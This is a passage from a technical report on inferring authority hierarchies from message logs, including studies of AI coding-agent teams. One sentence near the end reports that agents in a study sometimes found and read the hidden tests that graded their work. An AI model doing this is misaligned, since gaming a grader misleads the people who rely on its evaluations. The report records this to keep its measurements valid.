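Keeping only the first message in each pair treats whoever speaks first as the superior, whatever method is used to find the pairs. If a subordinate asks what to do next and the manager answers with an instruction, the filter keeps the question and drops the instruction. The filter can also create a hierarchy among equals. Suppose each pair among three colleagues has one conversation, which either person is equally likely to start. Six of the eight possible outcomes contain no cycle, so the filtered network has a three in four chance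 of scoring a perfect 1.

### Labels for what a message does

Pairing requires only the order of the messages. A finer filter classifies messages by communication act, meaning what each message does, and keeps only instructions.

The idea comes from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy of language that treats utterances as actions. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) codes conversations between AI agents playing the game *Among Us* using the theory's five classic categories: claims about the world (representatives), orders and requests (directives), promises (commissives), expressions of feeling or attitude (expressives), and pronouncements that make something so, such as a dismissal (declarations). In a message log, directives are the obvious candidates for links of authority.

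Designers of software agents turned such categories into labels called performatives. KQML, an early language for messages between agents, has performatives such as "tell" and "ask-if". Its successor, FIPA-ACL, defines 22 communicative acts. Roitman's message format has a field for one of eight performatives adapted from FIPA:

| Performative | Use | Does it suggest authority? |
| --- | --- | --- |
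| Request | Ask the recipient to do something | Yes, if the recipient is expected to comply |
| Propose | Suggest a course of action | Usually not |
| Accept, reject | Answer a proposal | Sometimes, as when a manager approves a plan |
| Inform | Share information | Usually not |
| Query | Ask a question | Usually not |
| Confirm, failure | Report that a task is complete or has failed | No |

The last column is an interpretation and isn't part of the format. It shows why a simple rule can go wrong. For example, a manager who only approves or rejects subordinates' proposals has a lot of authority but sends no requests.

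A label is useful only if the vocabulary includes a category for instructions. *μACP* (2026) reduces FIPA's performatives to four verbs (ping, tell, ask and observe), none of which means "do this". *HiBRIDGE* (2026), which describes a system for robots that talk with groups of people, distinguishes acts that start a topic from acts that respond to one, which would help a filter drop replies. But it removes the category for commands because that category didn't fit the conversations it studied.

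Many logs have no labels. *G2CP* (2026) notes that agents built on language models typically write to each other in ordinary language instead of a structured protocol. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) adds that current protocols standardise a message's envelope but not its meaning. In Roitman's A2A code, for example, a message has no performative, only a role of "user" or "agent". The role still helps a little, because it separates the side that delegates a task from the side that carries it out.

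### How well classifiers assign the labels

When senders don't label their messages, analysts can assign labels from the text. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, built a classifier to study how personality prompts change the way AI agents talk. They adapted four categories from Robert Bales's 1950 scheme for observing small groups: questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements.

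The classifier is a language model, GPT-4o-mini, run at its least random setting. It labels segments, which are stretches of a message that serve a single purpose, so a message that rejects one idea and then offers another has two segments. It labels each segment yes or no for every category, and a segment can belong to more than one. A segment counts as a question only if it seeks information, so an order phrased as a question doesn't count.

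Keluskar and colleagues then had Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, relabel messages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Act | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgement | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Disagreement | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Question | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Raw agreement between judges is highest for disagreements, but kappa is lower than for acknowledgements. Disagreements are rare in most teams, so two judges who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time anyway.

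These results support a filter that drops acknowledgements more than one that keeps instructions. The scheme has no category for instructions. They would presumably count as suggestions, along with ideas from equals, and Keluskar and colleagues report no kappa for suggestions. Agreement between two models also doesn't show that people would assign the same labels, because both models can make the same mistakes.

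Word lists are simpler and easier to reproduce. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) used them on messages from teams of three AI agents in a survival game. Its list for acknowledgements, which includes "ok", "got it", "agreed" and "roger", matched 5.3% of messages from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.1% of those from Gemma 4, both Google models. Questions appeared in under 2% of messages, while 73.7% of Gemini's messages and 52.2% of Gemma's contained an imperative verb.

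Acknowledgements were far more common in the teams that Keluskar and colleagues studied. In coding tasks without a personality prompt, they made up between 23% and 56% of all acts, depending on the model. The two studies differ in their tasks, their definitions and what they count, so neither figure can replace a count in another log.

In the survival game, dropping acknowledgements would remove only about one message in 18. Most loops probably consist of agents telling each other what to do. The game gives agents different specialities but no ranks, so a low score after filtering would be correct. It also sends every message to all teammates, so a plain message graph would link everyone to everyone. An analyst would have to identify recipients from the names in the text instead, and about 44% of messages address a particular teammate.

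Word lists can overcount or undercount. Tessera and colleagues also used a language model to classify what a sample of messages did. In the same set of games, it labelled 39.8% of Gemini's messages and 32.0% of Gemma's as assigning an action to a teammate, far fewer than contained an imperative. Its labels for this act were consistent when it repeated part of the work (kappa 0.85), but nobody compared them with human judgements. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), by contrast, a language model found 3.3 times as many mentions of objects in 60 messages as word patterns did, partly because agents wrote phrases such as "the lamp" instead of the simulator's own names.

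### Ten messages, filtered eight ways

In the following invented log, a lead directs a coder and a writer, and the coder directs a tester.

| No. | Link | Label | Answers | Words | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lead → Coder | Request | – | 120 | Build a login page |
| 2 | Coder → Lead | Accept | 1 | 3 | Agreement |
| 3 | Coder → Tester | Request | – | 60 | Test the page |
| 4 | Tester → Coder | Query | 3 | 8 | Which browsers to cover |
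| 5 | Coder → Tester | Inform | 4 | 6 | Names of two browsers |
| 6 | Tester → Coder | Inform | 3 | 40 | Two failures, and a demand to fix one before release |
| 7 | Lead → Writer | Request | – | 80 | Draft a help page |
| 8 | Writer → Coder | Query | – | 12 | Meaning of an error code |
| 9 | Coder → Writer | Inform | 8 | 25 | Explanation of the code |
| 10 | Writer → Lead | Confirm | 7 | 15 | Draft finished |

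The ten messages form eight links, all of them on cycles.

| Filter | Messages left | Links left | Flow hierarchy | Krackhardt hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1–10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| At least two messages per link | 3–6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disparity filter at 0.05 | None | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| At least 30 words | 1, 3, 6, 7 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| At least 50 words | 1, 3, 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
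| Drop "accept" and "confirm" | 1, 3–9 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Drop everything that answers a message | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep only requests | 1, 3, 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The threshold keeps only the two people who talk most, and they talk in both directions. The disparity filter keeps nothing, whether the weights are messages or words. The length filter gives the right tree with a limit of 50 words but a loop with a limit of 30, and the analyst can't tell from the log which limit to choose.

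Three filters give a perfect score of 1, but one of them, dropping all replies, gives the wrong network. It keeps the writer's question to the coder, which puts the writer above the coder. A score of 1 shows only that the remaining links contain no cycle, so the analyst also has to check the links.

A filter must also allow the score to be low. If the analyst used the organisation chart to decide which messages carry authority, and so dropped every message sent up the chart, the score would be 1 for any log. The rule has to be based on the messages themselves. Keeping only requests meets this requirement, because the score would fall if the tester also sent requests to the lead.

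### Why a label may be wrong

The sender chooses each message's label, and nobody else may be able to check it. *CoordX Types* (2026) points out that FIPA defines its acts by the sender's beliefs, uncertainty and choices, which another agent can't observe. Neither the original KQML paper nor FIPA's specification of message structure describes how to verify who sent a message. If agents label every upward message "inform", keeping only requests gives a hierarchy score of 1, whatever the upward messages contain.

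Even an accurate label doesn't show that a message's sender has authority. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) explains that a referee who says "foul" makes it a foul, but a player who says the same word changes nothing. Likewise, an employee who asks the director to sign a form and a director who asks an employee to write a report both send requests.

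Other kinds of message can also contain instructions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives the example "The window is open", which may be information, a request to close the window or a warning about the cold. Message 6 in the log is labelled "inform" and answers an earlier message, so both of the finer filters drop it, even though it contains an instruction for the coder to fix something.

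Splitting messages into segments, as Keluskar and colleagues do, deals with part of the problem. A classifier could label the test results in message 6 as a report and the demand as a directive. The link from tester to coder would then remain, and flow hierarchy would be 0.50 instead of 1. The open window example is harder to classify because the words are the same in all three readings and only the situation differs.

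A report with no instruction in it can still influence people. If the tester had written only that two tests failed, the coder might still have held back the release. An analyst who drops reports is measuring the right to direct others and ignoring the power to change their minds. That is reasonable when comparing a log with an organisation chart, but a poor choice for finding out who shapes decisions.

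### When only metadata is visible

All filters based on labels or text require access to the contents of messages. Dangol notes that if the contents are encrypted, an observer can still see each message's sender, recipient, time, length and direction. The observer can therefore still use thresholds, the disparity filter, length limits and pairing by timing, but usually can't filter by performative or *reply_to* field, because these are part of the encrypted content.

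Metadata can reveal more than these filters use. Dangol trained a classifier on traffic between real AI agents, and it identified the type of task from metadata six times as often as chance. That success disappeared on workflows whose shape wasn't in the training data. The classifier also identified only whole tasks, and recognising that a group of agents is reviewing a contract doesn't show which message was the instruction.

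The order of events is a better clue. In A2A, an agent looks up another agent before delegating a task to it, so lookups in a directory service show the direction of delegation without any message text. An observer who sees only the network traffic may miss the lookup and must then rely on the weaker rule that whichever agent writes first is in charge.

### Judging a message by what the recipient does

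The best way to answer doubts about labels is to check what happened after the message arrived. Munindar Singh proposed something similar for agent languages. *G2CP* summarises his argument that the meaning of a message should rest on social commitments others can observe, not on private states of mind. An agent that accepts a task takes on a commitment, and a log can show whether the agent kept it.

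Roitman's audit log records whether each task was completed, failed or rejected, so an analyst could compare the share of A's requests that B carries out with the share of B's that A carries out. If B nearly always complies and A often refuses, A probably has authority over B, whatever labels they use. Suppose the analyst keeps only the messages in the ten-message log that led the recipient to start new work other than answering. If the coder fixed the failure, messages 1, 3, 6 and 7 remain, with a flow hierarchy of 0.50 and a Krackhardt hierarchy of 0.75.

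This test also filters out instructions that never took effect. Sreedhar and colleagues simulated agents that receive more messages than they can read. At one level of unwanted traffic, agents that read messages in order of arrival missed every request. A log of sent messages would still contain a link for each missed request, but a log of what the recipients read or did would not.

Behaviour can be ambiguous too, since the coder may have been about to fix the failure anyway. Only an experiment can settle that. Tessera and colleagues tested whole teams by removing communication. On the game's hardest setting, the share of the available coordination reward that Gemini's teams earned fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and that of Gemma's teams fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. The messages clearly affected what the agents did. To find out who directs whom, a researcher would have to block one link at a time and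 watch the recipient.

Even then, the result would measure influence more than authority. People act on a fire alarm or a customer's complaint without taking orders from anyone. A director whose staff know what to do may give no orders for weeks and still have authority over them.

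## Can the links alone show which ones were added

The links alone can show which ones were added in some networks but not in others. In a dense ranking, one report from bottom to top stands out because it conflicts with many other links. In a ring, or in a chain or tree where everyone replies, several different organisations would produce exactly the same links. Graded measures such as agony therefore suit networks where the original direction of command can still be inferred from the links after replies and reports are added, and filters that read labels or text suit networks where it can't.

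### Networks with more than one possible top

A rule that identifies the person at the top using only the pattern of links, and not people's names, cannot pick out one person in a ring of ten people with equal links, because every position in the ring is identical. If everyone took the name of the next person round the ring, the list of links would stay the same, so the rule would have to give the same name as before. That name would now belong to someone else, but a rule that ignores names should still pick the same person.

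In a chain of ten people where everyone replies, swapping the first person with the last, the second with the ninth, and so on leaves the links unchanged. The two ends can be identified from the links because each has only one contact, but the swap makes them interchangeable, so the links don't show which end gives the orders.

In a star where all nine subordinates reply, the hub is easy to find because it has nine contacts and everyone else has one. But every link now runs both ways, so the links don't show who gives the orders. The hub could be a manager with nine subordinates, a clerk who takes requests from nine colleagues, or a deputy who takes orders from one of the nine and passes them to the other eight.

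The same ambiguity affects every tree in which everyone replies. If all the instructions point away from the head and each instruction gets a reply, the message graph is the same whichever member is the head. A tree of 15 people therefore has 15 possible heads.

Guessing the wrong head reverses fewer links in a bushy tree than in a chain, because it reverses only those on the path between the guessed head and the real one. In the 15-node tree, a head chosen at random gives the right direction for 11.7 of the 14 lines of command on average. In the chain of ten it gives 4.5 of nine, no better than tossing a coin for each. An analyst who assumes that heads sit at the centre would get all 14 right in the 15-node tree, because its director does sit there, but the analyst can't confirm that assumption from the links.

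A single report is enough to create ambiguity. If one worker in the 15-node tree writes to the director, the message completes a cycle of four links. Removing any one of these links leaves a perfect tree, with a different person at the top in each case.

### Finding 500 added links among 15,500

Sun, Ajwani and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking Cycles in Noisy Hierarchies*, tested whether added links can be identified. They wanted to clean up taxonomies, in which a link means that one thing is a kind or a part of another, so there should be no cycles. In one test they generated a random acyclic network with 1,500 nodes and 15,000 links, added 500 links to create cycles, and applied 12 methods that break cycles by removing links.

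Most of the methods infer a ranking and then remove links that violate it. Some rankings come from agony and others from TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. *Precision* is the share of removed links that were among the 500 added links, and *recall* is the share of those 500 that a method removed.

| Method | Links removed | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth-first search | 6,516 | 0.014 | 0.182 |
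| PageRank ranking | 1,610 | 0.230 | 0.740 |
| Feedback arc set, greedy approximation | 1,044 | 0.446 | 0.932 |
| TrueSkill, forward removal | 931 | 0.515 | 0.958 |
| TrueSkill, backward removal | 968 | 0.501 | 0.970 |
| TrueSkill, greedy removal | 562 | 0.827 | 0.930 |
| TrueSkill, vote of the three | 535 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| Agony, forward removal | 809 | 0.595 | 0.962 |
| Agony, backward removal | 810 | 0.598 | 0.968 |
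| Agony, greedy removal | 536 | 0.899 | 0.964 |
| Agony, vote of the three | 515 | 0.928 | 0.956 |
| Vote of all six ranking methods | 507 | 0.937 | 0.950 |

The combined vote found 475 of the 500 added links and wrongly removed 32 original ones. It gives each link a score that is 0 if the link is consistent with the ranking and otherwise rises in proportion to the violation (*ATP*, 2018). Depth-first search, which drops links as it encounters them, did worse than random removal, which would have a precision of 0.032.

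The feedback arc set has low precision because the greedy method only approximates the smallest such set. Removing the 500 added links would have broken every cycle, so the smallest set has at most 500 links, but the greedy method removed 1,044.

These results are good evidence that structure can identify added links when the original network is dense and the additions are few and random. The test network had 30 original links for every added one. A ten-person chain with one added report from bottom to top has only nine original links. All ten links form a single cycle, so a method that removes one link has a one in ten chance of picking the report. In a tree where everyone replies, half of all links are added replies.

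Cycles can help to find real errors, even though these aren't random. Liang et al. (2017), in *Graph-Based Wrong IsA Relation Detection in a Large-Scale Lexical Taxonomy*, used cycles to clean Probase, an automatically built taxonomy with tens of millions of relations. They removed 74,000 relations as wrong, with 91% accuracy. A cycle in a taxonomy must contain at least one false link, but a cycle in a message graph may consist entirely of genuine messages.

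### Removing the balanced part

Another possible repair is to delete the largest set of links in which every node has as many links coming in as going out. The size of this set equals the agony. The remaining links contain no cycles and can serve as the hierarchy. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2015) did this for 14 networks in *Exploring Hierarchies in Online Social Networks*. They rejected the simpler method of shrinking each strongly connected component to a single node, because people in the same component needn't have the same rank.

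The balanced part ranged from 13% of links in the file-sharing network Gnutella to 89% in one of two networks from the technology site Slashdot. It was 22% in Wiki-Talk, the only communication network in the set.

A network can have several largest balanced parts, but Lu and colleagues proved that the hierarchies left after removing different ones never contradict each other. In a ranking with the lowest agony, the links of any largest balanced part account for the whole penalty, so every other link runs down that ranking, whichever part the analyst removes. If one hierarchy puts u above v, no other can put v above u, because a path from u to v and a path from v to u can't both run down the same ranking.

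The result can still be wrong despite this agreement. When all eight workers in the 15-node tree report to the director, the director ranks below the division heads in the remainder, as in the agony ranking. When everyone in a tree replies once to each instruction, the balanced part is the whole network, so no links remain to rank anyone by. When only one worker reports to the director, the method deletes three genuine instructions along with the report.

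Lu and colleagues checked their rankings on a sample of 11.3 million links from Twitter. The rankings placed 88% of 430 celebrities in the top 1% of users. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the celebrities had at least 100,000 followers, so a simple count of followers might also have found them.

### Links that almost every good ordering sends backward

Several orderings may fit a network about equally well. In *Feedback arcs and node hierarchy in directed networks*, Zhao and Zhou (2016) therefore ran a randomised search for small feedback arc sets 200 times on each of seven networks and counted how often each link appeared in the resulting sets. Most links never appeared, while a few appeared in almost every run.

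In a food web from Florida Bay with 2,106 links, only six links had to run backward, and two of those were in every minimum set. When Zhao and Zhou randomised the link directions, about 601 had to run backward. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, 70 links had to run backward, compared with 405 when the directions were random, but in its metabolic network 555 had to, compared with 315.

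Whether the same count can identify the report depends on the density of the original links. In a ten-person chain with one report from bottom to top, each of the ten links appears in a tenth of the minimum sets, so the count cannot distinguish the report from the other links. If each person instead instructs everyone below, the report is the only single link whose removal breaks every cycle, so it appears in every minimum set and the count identifies it.

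A link that the method always picks out may belong to the original network. If eight workers reported to the director of the 15-node tree, the method would pick out the director's two original instructions every time and none of the eight added reports.

Zhao and Zhou also left out every two-way pair of links, because one link in each pair must run backward however the nodes are ordered. This removed 408 of the 2,359 links in the worm's nervous system. Csikos also leaves out these pairs for part of the DAG-ness measure.

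### What theory guarantees for random errors

Mathematicians have proved that some orderings can be approximately recovered from very noisy links. *Sorting Noisy Data with Partial Information* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) describes a result by Braverman and Mossel for networks in which every pair has a link, and each link independently follows the true order with a probability slightly above one half. With high probability, an algorithm can find the order with the fewest backward links. In that order, people are on average only a bounded number of places from their true positions, however large the network.

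Message graphs rarely link every pair of nodes, so Makarychev and colleagues studied incomplete networks. They used *semi-random* models, in which an imagined adversary makes some choices and the rest are random.

In the edge-flipping model, the adversary picks any acyclic network, and chance then selects each link with probability ε (epsilon). The adversary may reverse a selected link, leave it alone or add a link in the opposite direction, which is what a reply does. If ε is below 1/4, an algorithm can find an order with at most

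(1 + δ) × OPT + n × (a power of log n)

backward links. Here OPT is the smallest possible number, n is the number of people, and δ (delta) can be as small as the user likes. They note that almost the same proof works for any fixed limit on ε below 1/2. A log in which a random fifth of instructions receive replies therefore fits the model, but one in which every instruction does is outside it.

In the backward-edge model, chance adds each possible back-link with probability ε. The adversary may then delete some of them and add any forward links. The guarantee is an order with at most a constant times

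εn² + n(log n)^(3/2) (log log n)³

backward links. For a team of 15, the second term alone is larger than the 14 links in the tree, even if the constant is 1, so the result is useful only for large networks.

Both guarantees limit the number of backward links, but neither ensures that the algorithm finds the true order. In the backward-edge model, the adversary can match every random backward link with a forward link between the same two people. If there are no other links, the true order and its reverse have the same number of backward links, so an algorithm that returned the reverse would still satisfy the guarantee.

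### Links that someone chooses

The proof for the edge-flipping model relies on independent errors. For any one misleading solution, the probability that random errors support it is exponentially small. Makarychev and colleagues show that a limited list of solutions can represent all the others, and add up the probabilities over that list. Someone who knows how the score is computed and chooses the links can deliberately support a misleading solution, however unlikely that arrangement of links would be by chance.

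Despite the word "adversary", the guarantees in two ranking papers do not cover a person who decides which way a link points. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024), the adversary may add any comparisons between items but cannot falsify their outcomes. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) lets the adversary influence only which pairs the data include, and notes that this adversary is "not necessarily an 'attacker'".

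*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies errors chosen by an adversary. In its model, every item has a hidden strength, and each link records how often one item beats another. The adversary knows everything and may insert, delete or change links. With unlimited data on each pair, the true strengths can be recovered if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, more uncorrupted links than corrupted ones connect the two groups.

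A majority is necessary because the adversary could otherwise multiply the strengths in one group by a constant and change every link between the two groups to match. Comparisons within each group depend only on relative strengths, so they would still agree with the data. The network would be consistent, and the altered ranking would look as good as the true one.

The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because a message link records only a direction, but its condition explains the earlier cases well. In the chain with one report, one original link and one added link cross each divide between neighbours. In a tree where everyone replies, each line of command has one instruction and one reply. In both cases, neither the original links nor the added ones have a majority. In the dense ranking of ten, at least nine original links cross every divide, compared with one added link, the report.

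For random networks, Agarwal and colleagues found a sharp limit of one corrupted link in four per node. The limit is a quarter because about half of each node's links cross the divide when a network is split into equal halves, and corrupting half of those is enough for a tie. Their algorithm is proven to tolerate much less, at most 0.8% of each node's links, although it did better in experiments. Sparse networks have no comparable protection. Two real datasets from earlier research, GIF and YouTube, had divides where a single corrupted link could prevent recovery.

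### How much extra information is needed

Labeling one of the ten links can be enough to resolve the ring. If the labeled link is the report, the other nine form a chain with a known top. Labeling an instruction helps much less, because any of the other nine links could still be the report.

In a tree where everyone replies, an analyst who knows there is a single head needs one labelled instruction from the head to each direct subordinate. These labels are enough because they rule out a head in any of the branches, which fixes the other directions. All of them are needed because making a direct subordinate the head would reverse only the link between the two. The 15-node tree needs two labels, a chain needs one, and a ten-node star needs nine, although its hub is the easiest to find.

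Unanswered instructions can take the place of labels. If each instruction in a tree gets a reply with probability a, and the head has k direct subordinates, the links identify the head only when none of those subordinates reply to it, which has probability (1 − a)^k. For the 15-node tree, this probability is 64% when a fifth of instructions get replies, 25% when half do and 1% when nine in ten do.

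Lu and colleagues took the directions of 20% of the links in real networks as known and predicted the rest from the resulting ranking. The predictions were right for 78% of links in a Slashdot network and 83% in one from the review site Epinions, compared with 65% and 71% for a competing method.

Comparing how many messages two people send each other can identify the superior if instructions consistently outnumber replies. Suppose each message between them independently comes from the superior with probability p, and the analyst assumes that whoever sends more is in charge. To be right 95% of the time, the analyst needs three messages if p is 0.9, about 65 if p is 0.6 and about 6,800 if p is 0.51. If every instruction gets exactly one reply, the counts are always equal, and a longer log doesn't help.

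When counts are equal in both directions, timing can supply the missing direction. A baseline method in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same task, counts how often each step comes before each other step, and breaks any remaining cycle at its lightest link. The equivalent for a message log would be to count who starts each exchange, which works only if superiors usually write first. Breaking cycles at the lightest link can also remove a real link of authority, since the lightest link may be a director's one short order.

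## What the loops in AI agent traffic consist of

Only some of the loops in AI agent traffic weaken a chain of command. In teams with a lead agent, most loops are results and progress reports going back to the lead, which keeps control of the work. In teams without a lead, loops come from equals contacting each other, so a low hierarchy score looks correct. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, two-way links are rare even though nobody is in command. All flow hierarchy figures in this section are calculated from the studies' published counts of agents, links and messages.

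### A lead and its workers

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) describes teams built with an explicit chain of command. One agent, the lead, receives a programming task and hands out parts of it through a tool called *delegate_agent*. Each worker sees only its own part, and its final message goes back to the lead. The lead decides how many workers to start, usually up to a limit of five, and can give an earlier worker more to do. In the basic version, the agents can't send any other messages.

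The message graph of such a team is a star in which every link has a reply, so flow hierarchy and Krackhardt's score are both 0. Keeping only the delegations raises both to 1. This filter doesn't require reading any text, because each delegation is a tool call and the reply is that call's result.

The unfiltered score can rise when coordination goes wrong. In one version, the lead keeps working while its workers run. With minimal instructions, these leads often acted on partial results or ended the task before their workers had finished. With the same instructions, teams whose leads waited for each result scored about six points higher on the task, out of 100. If one of five workers never delivers its result, one of the nine remaining links is not part of any cycle, so flow hierarchy is 0.11 and Krackhardt's score is 0.33. If two results are missing, flow hierarchy is 0.25.

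With minimal instructions, leads in teams built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 started at most 0.4 workers per task on average. So in at least six tasks out of ten, the lead worked alone and the message graph had no links to score.

Weighting the loops by how much traffic they carry doesn't recover the hierarchy here. Each completed delegation returns one result, so the message counts in the two directions are equal and the agony score is 0. Counting characters instead probably reverses the ranking. When two workers explored a program for the lead, their reports totaled about 17,000 characters, or 8,500 each. With 16 workers, the total was 75,000, or about 4,700 each. Samway and colleagues give assignment lengths only for workers who wrote code, and those fell from 1,400 characters to 400 as the team grew. If the explorers' assignments were about that long, their reports were six to twelve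 times as long as the assignments. The agony score would then be between 0.72 and 0.84, with the lead at the bottom.

These reports influence the lead. The workers run a program whose source code nobody on the team can see, and the lead uses what they find to write a copy. Teams that delegated only this exploration scored about 63 points, compared with 58 for a lead working alone with similar instructions. The loops would therefore belong in a network of influence but not in a network of authority, because the lead still decides who does what and writes essentially all the code.

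### What workers send when they can send anything

In another experiment, every agent also had a tool for messaging any other running agent. Workers used it mainly to report to the lead, sending it between 6.8 and 14.2 messages per task, depending on the model and the instructions. They sent each other at most 0.7 messages per task.

The next table covers teams that had detailed instructions for planning, writing and checking the code. Sol, Terra and Luna are three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from strongest to weakest. The last column compares each team with the same team without the messaging tool.

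| Lead and workers | Worker to lead, per task | Lead to worker, per task | Between workers, per task | Workers' questions answered | Change in task score, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sol, Sol | 14.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 74% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol, Luna | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 16% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra, Terra | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 28% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra, Luna | 12.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 20% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
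| Luna, Luna | 10.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

A question counts as answered only if the lead writes to that worker before the worker sends anything else, so the reply rates may miss some late answers. Workers most often asked where to find the original program after overwriting their copies. Other messages reported interim findings and failed checks, or proposed how parts of the code should fit together. Samway and colleagues conclude that the tool mostly carried status reports to a lead that would receive each worker's result anyway.

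The tool leaves the hierarchy scores of the full message graph at 0. Every worker already has links to and from the lead once its result arrives, and the few links between workers fall inside the same component.

An analyst who saw only the messaging tool's traffic would get a very different answer. In the all-Luna teams, leads sent an average of 0.2 messages per task and workers sent each other 0.3, so at most 20% of tasks can have included a message from the lead and at most 30% a message between workers. In at least half of the tasks, therefore, any messages went only from workers to the lead. A graph of those messages has no cycle, so it gets the maximum hierarchy score of 1, but with the lead at the bottom.

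Whether links represent messages sent or messages delivered also matters. The team software rejected about half of the Luna workers' messages, usually because the worker had put the recipient's name in the wrong field or written to an agent that didn't exist. A log of attempts would contain links to agents that received nothing.

### Teams of equals

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) studied teams in which any agent could message any other. It recorded 1,902 runs of coding tasks by agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams had up to eight agents in the main experiments and up to 16 in an extension. In the *distributed* task, different agents held different parts of a specification, and none knew which parts the others held. In the *chained* task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a process and had to agree with its neighbours on how the steps would connect.

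Much of the traffic consisted of first contacts, which Destefanis and Aste call a round of introductions. On the distributed task, teams of eight sent 71.3 messages per run, or 1.27 for each of the 56 possible sender–recipient pairs. Teams of two sent about three per pair. In one batch of runs, 90% of the pairs that ever made contact had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In a repeat with identical prompts, teams of eight took about three fifths of the period to reach 90%.

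The term "introduction" describes only the timing. The logs recorded who wrote to whom, when and at what length, but not the text, so a first contact could have been a greeting, a question or an order.

Many of the messages appear to have been questions. The specification had only four parts, so four agents in each team of eight had none. These four sent 62% of all messages, an average of 13.7 each, compared with 8.4 for each agent that held a part. Destefanis and Aste explain that an agent without a part has to ask the others for everything. If every link in the message graph is treated as an instruction, these four agents would seem to give most of the orders, even though they had the least to contribute.

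First contacts alone can bring the hierarchy scores to 0. If a network isn't strongly connected, its members can be split into two groups with no links from the second group to the first. With eight agents, such a split means at least seven of the 56 possible links are missing, so any network with 50 or more links must be strongly connected. On the distributed task, agents contacted close to the maximum of seven peers each, so many of these networks are probably strongly connected and score 0.

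### Dropping single contacts

Destefanis and Aste also drew a graph that joins two agents only if at least one of them sent the other two or more messages. On the distributed task, agents in a team of eight still averaged 5.47 partners out of a possible seven, and an agent's partners were usually partners of each other too. On the chained task, the average was 2.99 partners.

This graph ignores direction, so it has no hierarchy score, but an upper limit can be estimated from a separate count of how many peers each agent wrote to at least twice. On the distributed task, this count averaged 5.0 in one batch and 3.0 in the other, or about 32 directed links per team. The undirected graph joins about 22 pairs of agents. If both counts cover the same runs, about ten pairs wrote to each other repeatedly in both directions, which puts about 20 of the 32 links on cycles. Flow hierarchy, pooled over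 the runs, is then at most about 0.37. The same calculation gives a rougher limit of 0.5 for the chained task.

Two-way traffic therefore continued after the introductions. A threshold of two messages would not make these teams look hierarchical, and there is no sign that it should.

Larger teams relied more on broadcasts, which go to everyone at once. On a chained task with 16 steps, broadcasts rose from 12.3 per run with eight agents to 34.0 with 16, while messages to a named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2. In 12 of the 20 runs with 16 agents, broadcasts were the only messages. If the analyst leaves them out, these runs have no links. If each broadcast counts as a link to every teammate and b of the n agents broadcast, then

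flow hierarchy = (n − b) / (n − 1)

The score measures only how many agents stayed silent. With 16 agents, it is 0.80 if four of them broadcast and 0 if all of them do.

Agents also coordinated through shared files. When the rules required this, about a quarter of runs had no messages. Destefanis and Aste make each file a node, with a link from an agent to a file it writes and from a file to an agent that reads it. This captures coordination that doesn't appear in a message graph, but it also adds a new kind of loop, because an agent that writes a file and later reads it forms a two-link cycle without involving any other agent.

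Any of these scores can be unreliable when measured from a single run. In one configuration of the distributed task, runs averaged 31.4 messages in one batch and 2.0 in the other, although the model and prompts were identical. A run with only two messages scores 0 if the second is a reply to the first, and 1 otherwise.

### Naming a coordinator

In some teams, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator. If this had created a chain of command, the coordinator should have become a hub. Destefanis and Aste looked for a hub with the disparity filter, which keeps links that carry an unusually large share of an agent's traffic. In teams of eight, the filter kept none of 1,170 links on the distributed task and two of 1,077 on the chained task, and naming a coordinator made no difference.

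The filter result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter would also keep nothing in a perfect star where a manager exchanges the same number of messages with each of seven subordinates.

The number of partners is better evidence. In a star of eight agents, the average agent has 1.75 partners, and the manager's partners don't write to each other. Agents in the distributed teams had 5.47 partners on average, and most of those partners were also in contact with each other, so these teams were clearly not stars.

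Naming a coordinator didn't reliably improve results either. In the main runs, agents had sometimes found and read the hidden tests that graded their work, so Destefanis and Aste did 244 more runs in which agents couldn't access those tests. When agents could choose whether to share files, 23 of 31 teams with a coordinator succeeded, compared with 26 of 31 without one. The differences under the other two file rules were smaller.

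This tests the effect of naming an agent coordinator more than the effect of giving it authority. Only the coordinator's own prompt mentioned the role, so its teammates had no instruction to obey it, and every agent could still write to every other. Destefanis and Aste leave it to later work to test teams in which all messages must pass through a coordinator.

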